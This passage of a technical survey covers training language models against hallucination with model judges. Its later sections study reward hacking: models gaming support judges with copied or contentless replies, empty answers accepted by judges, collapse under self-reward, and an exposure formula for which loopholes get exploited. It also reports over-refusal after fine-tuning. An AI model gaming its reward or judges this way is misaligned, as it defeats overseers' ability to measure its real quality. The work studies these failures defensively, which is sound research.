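The gains carried over to the last three sets, which did not contribute to the training data. Google's own summary, *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding* (Ye and Sun, 2024), describes relative improvements of over 30%; a rise from 52% to 68%, for example, is an improvement of about 30%. Answer accuracy hardly changed, except that Llama's score on questions with many answers fell from 21% to 17%.

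Higher citation recall doesn't always mean less hallucination. The prompted models often misplaced citations or cited a related passage that didn't support the sentence, and fixing these faults raises the score without removing any invented content. Ye and colleagues also found that the prompted models added more material that was not in the passages, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from reducing this.

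Training Llama on text-bison's answers instead of its own raised citation recall on the Google searches from 51% to 59%. Recall was also higher on every other set except customer service. The labelling method was the same, so the improvement came from using a better model's answers, as expected with distillation.

The list of unsupported sentences, which a yes/no filter would have discarded, is also useful after training. The model can search for evidence for each listed sentence and then rewrite its answer, using up to four model calls in total. This raised Llama's citation recall on Google searches from 51% to 62%.

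### Correcting the answer, or planting the error

A rejected answer is often mostly right, so *RAG-HAT* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the news company NewsBreak, fixes the unsupported part. Its detector, a Llama 3 8B model trained on RAGTruth's human annotations, labels hallucinations and describes each fault. A stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, uses the description to rewrite the answer. If the detector still finds a fault in the new version, GPT-4 Turbo tries again.

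The corrected answer and the original, which are often nearly identical, form a preference pair for DPO. Song and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,721 pairs. On 450 test tasks, human annotators found hallucinations in 34.4% of the model's answers before training and 25.7% after.

They also tried the much simpler fix of having the original model answer again whenever the detector flagged its first answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored all three versions.

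| Share of answers flagged by GPT-4 Turbo | Original model | One retry | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, 450 tasks | 51.3% | 44.2% | 41.3% |
| Web questions, 1,000 tasks | 46.7% | 38.8% | 37.9% |

A single retry gave most of the benefit without any training. However, the detector must check every answer, and users can't see the text as the model writes it. A developer who already has a detector should still try retrying before building a training set.

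Another approach is to damage a good answer, so that the developer knows which version is worse. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) used a language model to replace names and other details in reference summaries with false ones, then rewrote some sentences to add unsupported information. It treated the reference summary as the preferred answer. This needs no judge, but the labels are still wrong if the reference summary contains something unsupported.

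The kind of damage affected the results. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 0.73 for faithfulness after plain supervised fine-tuning. DPO with replaced details alone gave 0.71, and adding one rewritten sentence raised this to 0.77. With much heavier rewriting, the score fell back to 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that large changes teach the model to prefer the reference summary for its style instead of its accuracy. That seems plausible, though it doesn't explain the poor result with replaced details alone.

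The benefit was also smaller for larger models. DPO raised the smallest model's score from 0.72 to 0.77, but it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.95 to 0.96, and supervised fine-tuning did equally well on that model. The larger model may rarely make errors as obvious as the planted ones.

Preference training may also make the model a less reliable judge for a second round. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning kept Qwen3-4B's confidence well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. A developer who plans to use the trained model's yes-probabilities as new labels should therefore choose the threshold again, using fresh human labels.

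### Labelling every token

Labelling every token shows which words in an answer were at fault, which a verdict on the whole answer does not. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) labelled answers this way in *RAGognizer*. They used facts that appeared on Wikipedia with references dated after May 23, 2024, so that the models they tested could not have learned them in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions about these facts. Each question came once with a passage that answered it and once with only similar, unhelpful passages.

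Four open models answered the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the tokens that the passages did not support. One person checked 100 whole answers, and Gemini's labels matched that person's judgements with an F1 of 95.4%. The check did not cover the exact position of the marked tokens.

The researchers attached a small network, called a detection head, to a middle layer of the language model. The head estimates the probability that each token is hallucinated. Training then minimises

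> loss = next-token loss + λ × detection loss,

with λ set to 1. The detection loss is large when the head disagrees with Gemini's labels. Its corrections pass through the head into the earlier layers of the language model, so the model itself changes as well.

These results are for Llama 2 7B. The last row is calculated from the published refusal rate and the model's accuracy in deciding whether to answer.

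| | Original | Plain fine-tuning on reference answers | Joint training with detection head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, all questions | 57% | 44% | 13% |
| Hallucination rate, answerable questions | 43% | 61% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate, unanswerable questions | 71% | 27% | 11% |
| Answerable questions refused | 10% | 58% | 4% |

Joint training did far better than plain fine-tuning. The gain was much smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-4B (from 5.6% to 3.6%), because it already rarely hallucinated on these questions.

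The 61% in the middle column must include at least some refusals counted as hallucinations, because the model answered only 42% of the answerable questions after plain fine-tuning. A refusal can contain a false claim, such as "the passages do not mention this", but that is a different fault from inventing a fact.

It is also unclear why the detection loss reduces hallucination, since nothing in it makes a hallucinated token less likely. Ridder and colleagues found that the model's internal activations separated supported from unsupported tokens more clearly after joint training, and they think this helps the model write. A simpler explanation may be that the two runs differed in their training text as well as in the detection head. The joint run appears to have learned from the four models' labelled answers, while plain fine-tuning used Gemini's reference answers. Repeating the joint run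 with λ set to 0 would show what the detection head contributes.

### Detectors that learn a judge's verdicts

The labels can also train a separate detector that reads a model's activations but leaves the model unchanged. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 7B answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, a data set of Wikipedia passages in which some questions have no answer. Mistral-7B, a model of about the same size, judged whether the passage fully supported each answer.

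They then trained five detectors to predict Mistral's verdicts from Llama's activations. On 5,000 held-out questions, the best detector gave a hallucinated answer a higher score than a supported one 86% of the time, and its yes/no predictions were right 80% of the time. It added a few milliseconds to answers that took over four seconds to generate, so it needs far less computation than a second language model.

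But "hallucinated" and "right" in these results are apparently defined by Mistral's verdicts. The results are good evidence that Llama's activations contain information that predicts those verdicts. They don't show how often the detector finds real hallucinations, because the study reports no human check of Mistral's labels.

The detector's accuracy could differ greatly from its rate of agreement with Mistral. Suppose that Mistral judges 80% of the answers correctly and that the detector agrees with Mistral on 80%. If the detector disagrees exactly where Mistral is wrong, it is right every time. If it disagrees only where Mistral is right, it is right 60% of the time. If its disagreements are unrelated to Mistral's errors, it is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

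Training tends to average out random errors in the labels, as the previous section showed, so the detector could be better than its teacher, Mistral. It could also learn Mistral's systematic errors. If Mistral accepts loose paraphrases, the detector will learn to accept them too, and its answers will be marked correct when it is tested on held-out data with Mistral's labels.

As a baseline, Salehmohamed and colleagues also tried to predict the labels from how closely each answer resembled the reference answer. This ranked pairs correctly only 41% to 42% of the time, and even with the direction reversed it would be right less than 60% of the time. Supported answers should resemble the reference much more than hallucinated ones do. The result may be weak because the unanswerable questions have no reference answer, but it could also mean that many of the labels are wrong.

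A small number of human labels would help settle this. People could label a few hundred answers on which the detector and Mistral disagree, to see which is usually right. They could also label a random sample of the answers on which the two agree, to find the errors they share.

### When "no" becomes a refusal

In the *RAGognizer* experiment, Llama 2 refused more than half of the questions it could have answered after plain fine-tuning. Mistral became similarly overcautious after plain fine-tuning on company reports. The training data in both cases contained many refusals, and a model can lower its loss by learning that refusals are common without learning when they are appropriate.

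Wrong labels make this worse, as the earlier arithmetic on abstentions showed, but accurate labels don't prevent it. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on trivia questions, which the models answered from memory. The researchers compared their own method, VeriFY, with a standard one they call knowledge probing, which trains a model to refuse the questions it previously got wrong.

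| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Refused after a correct answer by the original model | Other refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 55.5% | 40.5% | – | 4.0% |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 38.5% |
| VeriFY | 50.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 28.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 0.9% |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 11.2% |

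Knowledge probing cut Qwen's wrong answers from 40.5% to 5.7%, but the model also refused questions it had answered correctly before, and these made up 22% of all questions. Reporting only the fall in wrong answers would therefore overstate how well the method worked.

VeriFY trains a model to check its answer before deciding whether to give it or refuse. To build each training example, the model answers a question, and a larger model writes a related question to test that answer. The first model answers the related question separately, then answers the original question again. If a judge finds the two answers to the original question consistent, the example ends with the answer. Otherwise, it ends with a refusal. After training, the model writes out all of these steps itself.

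These examples inevitably contain wrong answers, which the model should not learn to repeat. Altinisik and colleagues exclude the wrong answers from the loss but leave them in the text, so the model sees the mistake and learns only from what follows. To find the wrong answers, they use the trivia set's reference answers and, for the test questions, two larger judges. The same technique could work with answers that a support judge has rejected, as long as a corrected version follows each one.

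With VeriFY, Qwen gave 16.5 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones per 100 questions than with knowledge probing. Knowledge probing is therefore the better choice for Qwen if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a correct one does good. For Gemma, the threshold is between three and four times.

The training examples also transferred badly between model families. After training on Gemma-2-9B's examples, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 0.3% of the questions. The researchers suspect that each family represents uncertainty differently. Another likely reason is that the examples record which questions Gemma could answer, and Qwen can answer different ones. Support labels should transfer better because they depend on the passage and not on which facts a model learned in training, but this experiment doesn't test that.

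Retrieved passages make it harder to tell which refusals are wrong. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on short factual questions. When all the retrieved passages were irrelevant, the models often refused questions that they could answer correctly without any passages. In one example, a model can correctly say when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, but replies "I don't know" when it is given a passage about bobsledding.

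Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal. It is a fault in a general assistant, but it is the right behaviour for an assistant that must answer only from a contract, since the passages don't contain the answer. A developer who measures over-refusal must therefore first decide whether the model may use its memory. Refusing when a passage does contain the answer is wrong for both kinds of assistant.

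The researchers tested two kinds of training. Refusal-aware tuning, which resembles knowledge probing, made over-refusal worse. In-context fine-tuning reduced it by training the model on both helpful and irrelevant passages, with a refusal as the target only if neither the passages nor the model's memory contained the answer. Training for strict support would require a refusal as the target whenever the passages lack the answer, even if the model remembers it. They also found that better refusals did not always come with higher overall accuracy.

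A cautious model may also write shorter answers. Song and colleagues noticed that their model wrote less after training, because a shorter answer has fewer places for a hallucination. To counter this, they took some of the corrected answers, deleted a random sentence from each, and added the shortened versions to the training data as rejected answers. This produced 4,551 of their 19,721 pairs. The benefit seems to have been small. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the final model 54.1% of the time over a version that lacked both these pairs and another addition to the data, and 51.5% of the time over a version that lacked only the other addition.

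The same method should also reduce needless refusals. When the passage answers a question, the developer can pair a supported answer with "The source does not say" and mark the refusal as rejected. The labels must be reliable here too, because an unsupported answer labelled as supported would teach the model to prefer an invented answer to an honest refusal.

### Scoring with the judge that made the labels

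A judge that labelled the training data will miss the same kinds of error when it scores the trained model. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are unsupported and the judge detects 12 of them. If training corrects only those 12, the judge will detect no unsupported answers, although 8 remain.

The studies differ a good deal in how far they avoid this.

| Study | Source of the labels | Main scorer |
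|---|---|---|
| *Self-Alignment for Factuality* | The model itself | FActScore and a fine-tuned GPT-3 |
| Xie and colleagues | FenCE with three lookup tools | Automatic fact-check with the same lookup tools |
| Ye and colleagues | Entailment model | The same entailment model |
| Song and colleagues | Trained detector, with corrections by GPT-4 Turbo | The detector, GPT-4 Turbo and people |
| Salehmohamed and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Apparently Mistral-7B |
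| Altinisik and colleagues | Reference answers and larger models | Reference answers |

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model may favour passages that fully support a sentence and miss partial support. The same model chooses the training examples and scores the results, so this bias would affect both. Some of the gains, such as the rise from 23% to 60% on questions with many answers, are probably too large to be explained by the bias alone, but without human labels we can't tell how much it contributes.

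*RAG-HAT* allows a direct comparison, because three scorers judged the same 450 test tasks before and after training.

| Scorer | Hallucination rate before | After | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training detector | 36.9% | 22.7% | 14.2 | 38.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 51.3% | 41.3% | 10.0 | 19.5% |
| People | 34.4% | 25.7% | 8.7 | 25.3% |

All three scorers found that the model improved, but people confirmed only about 60% of the fall in hallucinations that the detector reported. The detector reported more hallucinations than people did before training and fewer afterwards, as we would expect if the model had learned to avoid the errors the detector can catch. Song and colleagues, however, say that the human results closely match the automatic ones and support the view that the automatic results are reliable.

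GPT-4 Turbo's judgements show the smallest relative fall, mainly because it flagged so many answers at the start. In percentage points, the fall was close to the one in the human judgements. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the corrections that the model learned from, so it wasn't fully independent either. A second judge that played no part in creating the training data would be a better check, although both judges may make the same mistakes.

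The human figures are uncertain too. With 450 answers from each model, the 8.7-point fall has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points if the two sets are treated as independent samples. Halving that margin would take about 1,800 human-labelled answers from each model. Annotators should see the old and new answers mixed together, without knowing which model wrote them. They should also record how many answerable questions each model refused.

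## Reinforcement learning with a model as live judge

A fixed set of labels contains only the errors that the judge made before training. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores new answers at every step, and the model's answers shift towards whatever the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. Error rates measured before training therefore no longer apply, as in the earlier example of a plain and a fluent style.

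*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which a high score usually goes with real quality early in training, but further training pushes the model towards unusual answers, on which the score is a much worse guide to quality. A score also hides differences between answers. A careful summary and a single copied sentence can both count as fully supported, and the model will drift towards whichever is easier to produce.

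If a model judges its own answers, each training step also changes the judge. Wang and colleagues warn that when the judge and the trained model change together, they often end up with the same blind spots.

### RLFH: the model in training is the judge

RLFH, short for Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination, works this way. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, first described it, and the paper appeared at a conference in 2025. Each round of training has six steps:

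1. The model answers a question from memory. The training questions were 10,000 items from HotpotQA, a set based on Wikipedia.
2. The same model splits its answer into sentences, and each sentence into atomic facts, which are single claims that it can check separately.
3. A search finds Wikipedia passages for each claim. The model reads them and labels the claim correct, wrong or vague, where vague means that the passages don't settle it. Correct and wrong claims that the answer had hedged get labels of their own.
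4. The model rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5.
5. Fixed formulas turn the labels and ratings into rewards, and the program attaches each reward to the token where the claim or sentence ends.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, updates the model, which then writes and judges the next answers.

Leaving out a floor for uninformative sentences, the two rewards are:

> truthfulness reward of a claim = value of its label × size of its rating value
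>
> informativeness reward of a sentence = 1.2 × log(1 + sum of its claims' rating values)

For Qwen2.5-7B, a correct claim was worth 0.45, a vague one −1.0 and a wrong one −1.7, and the top rating was worth 1.25. A sentence with one top-rated claim therefore gets 0.97 for informativeness, and its total reward is 1.54 if the claim is correct, −0.28 if it is vague and −1.15 if it is wrong. If the only possible labels are correct and wrong, including the claim raises the expected reward when it has more than a 43% chance of being judged correct. A second top-rated claim in the same sentence adds less informativeness, so the threshold rises to 59%. The weights determine how cautious the model becomes. Because vague claims reduce the reward, RLFH comes fairly close to rewarding support, although the model writes its answers without seeing the passages.

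Wen and colleagues also trained each model with frozen judges, which did not change during training. The scores below are the share of claims that were correct, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Judge during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Frozen DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.643 | 0.663 |
| Frozen Llama-3.1-8B | 0.666 | 0.675 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B | 0.668 | 0.679 |
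| The model in training | 0.668 | 0.686 |

On Llama, RLFH also beat four other methods. The best of these, supervised fine-tuning for factuality, scored 0.653, and a DPO version scored 0.645. Two methods that intervene while the model generates text scored 0.646 and 0.546.

A judge that changed during training therefore did at least as well as a frozen copy of the same model. But the run lasted only about 80 steps (one pass through 10,000 questions, at 128 per step), so the judge had little time to drift. The differences between the better judges are also small for tests with a few hundred questions.

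The scorer was a separate, much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. Wen and colleagues compared it with human labels on answers from three older systems. Its average scores were 4 points too high for two of the systems and 10 points too low for the third. The gains from RLFH were 3 to 5 points. The ranking of the methods may well be right, but human labels on the trained models' answers would be better evidence.

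The average score also doesn't show how much the models wrote. After training, Qwen replied to 59% of the requests for a biography, down from 73%. Its correct facts per biography fell from 20.9 to 17.5, and its wrong ones from 23.1 to 15.5. Llama's biographies had about 17 correct facts when it judged itself, but only 6 or 7 when frozen DeepSeek or Qwen was the judge. The reward formulas were the same, so the choice of judge alone can make a model write much less.

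RLFH has some protection against the model misreading a passage the same way twice, because the model answers from memory and then checks its claims against passages. The worked example in the checking prompt also lists the correct answer among the materials. A model that reads the same passage to write and to judge lacks this protection. Wen and colleagues themselves warn that a model may validate its own errors, and that the errors might then be hard for people to detect.

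### Supported answers that are less useful

Rewarding a model for supported answers can go wrong even when the judge is right. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, which is the setting closest to the one considered here. A separate 7-billion-parameter checker decided whether the passages supported each sentence, and the reward was the share of sentences it judged supported. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. An "empty" sentence is one the checker accepts after seeing only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

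| Training | Reward | Words per answer | Text copied from passages | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Support reward with KL penalty | 92.3% | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Support reward with copying penalty | 92.0% | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

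Trained on the support reward alone, the model reached a nearly perfect score by writing a few words, mostly copied. The KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour, stopped the extra copying but led to more refusals. A penalty on copying made the model refuse most questions.

Copying pays because copied sentences are rarely unsupported. In human labels for another data set, RAGTruth, 12.2% of the sentences that models had worded themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Pham and colleagues show that

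> reward = support rate of own sentences + share copied × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences).

With those figures, raising the share of copied sentences from 20% to 80% lifts the reward from 0.90 to 0.96, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. An audit of false acceptances wouldn't reveal the increase in copying, because the copied sentences are supported. Whether the copying is a fault depends on the use, since someone who wants the exact wording of a contract may be happy with quotations.

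Their remedy credits a sentence only if it is mostly in the model's own words, says more than the question does, and is supported by the passages. It also compares each sentence with all others sampled for that question, instead of giving every sentence in an answer the same reward. Across four models and five data sets, the share of own-worded sentences that were unsupported fell by 38% at the median, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. A judge from a different model family measured the first figure, and a second checker not used in training measured the other.

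Human annotators also found that training reduced unsupported sentences, but by less than the automatic judge did. On 250 questions, they found 33.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% of the trained model's, a relative fall of 25%. By the automatic judge's measure, the rate for the same model and data set fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, a relative fall of 38%.

The new reward discourages abstention. It counts only supported sentences, so a refusal receives no reward, and the trained models sometimes answered questions that the passages didn't cover. A developer who wants honest abstentions would have to reward them separately.

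### Rewards for detail and relevance

A model can also gain reward by giving irrelevant answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer from memory while a larger Llama model checked each claim against web search results. They report that a reward for accuracy alone can make answers much shorter, and that adding a reward for detail encourages padding. In one early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

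Their final reward has three parts:

> reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0),

where T is the number of claims, F is the number of supported ones, and λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. The table shows averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
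|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for accuracy and detail produced the most accurate answers in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims, but those answers had the lowest win rate with GPT-4o as judge. Adding the relevance reward to the accuracy reward lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points, which seems a good trade.

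Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different judge models for training and evaluation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judged relevance during training, and the published version of the claim checker scored the final answers. They did no human validation because of the cost, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. The live judge was also expensive, since its claim checks ran on 32 high-end GPUs, as many as the training itself. This expense makes self-judgement attractive.

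### All-or-nothing rewards

Padding can raise the average accuracy of an answer's claims, but it can't help if a single error removes the whole reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a reward of 1 if a Qwen3-32B judge found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. This test is looser than requiring support, because a claim that the documents don't mention can pass. The model again answered from memory. Hallucination here means a false claim or a wrong answer.

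| Qwen3-8B | Original | Reward for share of supported claims | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| Score on general requests (AlpacaEval) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short trivia questions, the model learned to answer 55% of them by saying it didn't know. Correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%, while wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%.

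All-or-nothing scoring can encourage a model to say less, because a short answer has fewer claims that could fail. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a model trained with a KL penalty of 0.001 gave very short, uninformative answers, and that a penalty of 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without that problem, so the right strength seems to vary between models.

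They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why those abilities were preserved. The run with the competing reward lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so it is unclear whether the same rule applied to it. But the all-or-nothing reward also did better on hallucination, which the stopping rule doesn't explain.

Turning the share of supported claims into a yes/no reward with a cut-off at 50% wasn't enough by itself to stop the model from losing quality. When the judge instead rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the judge's bias toward certain styles.

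### Answers with no content

In the failures described so far, the judge's verdicts were mostly defensible. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a training run in which the verdicts were plainly wrong. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared a model's answers with reference answers and was supposed to reward those that matched. It kept rewarding the model even after its replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only the sort of phrase that might introduce an answer.

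Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such empty replies to several judges. On questions from a mix of subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 under 1%. To fix this, they kept only the first sentence of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled these fragments wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples for a judge. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the empty replies and still agreed closely with people on normal answers (kappa 0.90). A 32-billion-parameter version accepted up to about 5% on one data set. These tests used fixed replies, and a model in training might find others that the judge accepts.

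The tasks had reference answers and no source passage, and newer judges may be harder to fool. But the risk also applies to support labels, and may be greater there, because even a careful judge could accept a reply that makes no claims. The reward must therefore include a separate check that the reply answers the question or properly abstains.

### Late decline under self-reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran self-reward for much longer than RLFH did. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each mathematics problem, then gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched the most common one, without checking any of them against the correct answer.

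At first this worked about as well as training on true answers. On the largest and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write near-random text that ended in the same final answer to almost any problem. Because all 32 answers then agreed, they earned full reward.

The damage can extend beyond the training task. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed when rewarded for their own confidence also got worse at code and general questions. Models that collapsed under majority voting did not get worse at these tasks, probably because the collapse had mainly affected their final answers rather than their reasoning.

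Three remedies delayed or avoided the collapse in the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues:

- Taking the majority answers from the original model, and keeping them fixed, gave stable training and similar accuracy.
- Setting aside 1% of the problems with true answers, about 174 of them, was enough to find a good point to stop.
- Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse over three passes through the data.

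A support judge checks each answer against a different passage, so one fixed answer would usually fail. The exception is "the passage does not say", which could pass for any question if the judge accepts it without checking the passage. RLFH also rewards the model for its answers, not its verdicts, so its judging changes only as a side effect of learning to answer. Both differences should make a collapse less likely, but an 80-step run can't show whether they prevent one.

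Freezing the judge keeps it from drifting, but the answers can still drift. In the runs that produced copied and empty replies, the judges were separate models that training didn't change.

### Predicting which errors training will find

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a developer can't fix them all. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a simple product can predict which one a model will exploit first:

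> exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time will fool it about 3.1 times per step on average. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 95% of the time will do so about 0.7 times. The first pattern is the greater danger, even though the judge catches a larger share of those answers.

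Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 14 types of empty reply. The model rarely produced such replies on its own (19 in 174,760), so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce each type at a chosen rate. They then ran 36 main training runs with seven judges. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 runs, and each time it first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the correct type in 6 of those 12 runs, and frequency alone in 2. In six further runs, frequency and error rate favoured different types, and the predictions the researchers had recorded before training were all correct.

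A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the model in training would exploit it. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was more likely to accept the empty replies. It led to exploitation in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy did so in only one.

Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight tries. GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same question. Under the paper's formula, an accepted answer gets a weight of 2.5 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but 0.5 if six pass. A false acceptance therefore affects training most when the model rarely answers correctly. When the judge checks for support, the hardest questions may be those that the passage doesn't answer. If abstaining on these questions gets no reward, an invented answer that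 the judge accepts will be the only success in its group.

The prediction covers only the first exploit. In several runs, the first pattern was later replaced by a second that the judge accepted even more readily. After fixing one weakness, a developer needs to repeat the measurement on the current model.

Exposure should be useful for support labels too, but the errors would be different. A small model almost never writes an empty reply unprompted, but it often paraphrases loosely or overstates slightly from the start. If 5% of answers contain an unsupported overstatement and the judge accepts 40% of those, the exposure at 256 answers per step is already 5.1 (0.05 × 0.40 × 256). In the main runs of this study, training did not exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.9, though that threshold may not hold for other tasks or larger models.

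### Checks while training runs

A different judge should score the checkpoints, because the training judge's scores can't reveal the errors it misses. In the study of copying, the standard support reward with a KL penalty reached a training score of 92.7%, and the sentence-level remedy reached 90.6%. But a separate judge preferred the first model's answers to the original model's only 44% of the time, compared with 51% for the remedy, so choosing by training score would have selected the worse model.

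*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) combined a second judge with a filter. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about whole books, and in early runs the model often exploited the judge, Qwen3-14B. They then added a filter that checked each answer for hedging, ambiguity and excessive length before grading, and an answer that failed lost all its rewards. The second judge, a much larger Qwen model, did the final evaluation. Accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%, but the gain comes from the whole method, not just the filter. Both judges are Qwen models, so they may share some errors.

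Some warning signs can be detected without labels. When accuracy collapsed under majority voting, the model's reward and its distance from the original model both jumped. In the run that ended in empty replies, that distance also surged while the answers became much shorter. A developer can record these quantities at every step and pause training when one of them changes abruptly. The slower shift towards copying might not cause an abrupt change, so the share of copied text and the refusal rate are also worth recording.

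Human checks are the most direct test, but the evidence for doing them during training is indirect. The closest measured case is using 174 known answers to mathematics problems to decide when to stop training early. Pham and colleagues had people check finished models.

For support labels, a person could read 100 newly accepted answers at each checkpoint. This sample would reveal a rise in the unsupported share from 10% to 30%, where the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, but it would miss a rise from 10% to 15%. The sample must come from the current model's answers. Also reading some of the highest-scoring answers should expose an exploit sooner, because training is about to make those answers more common.
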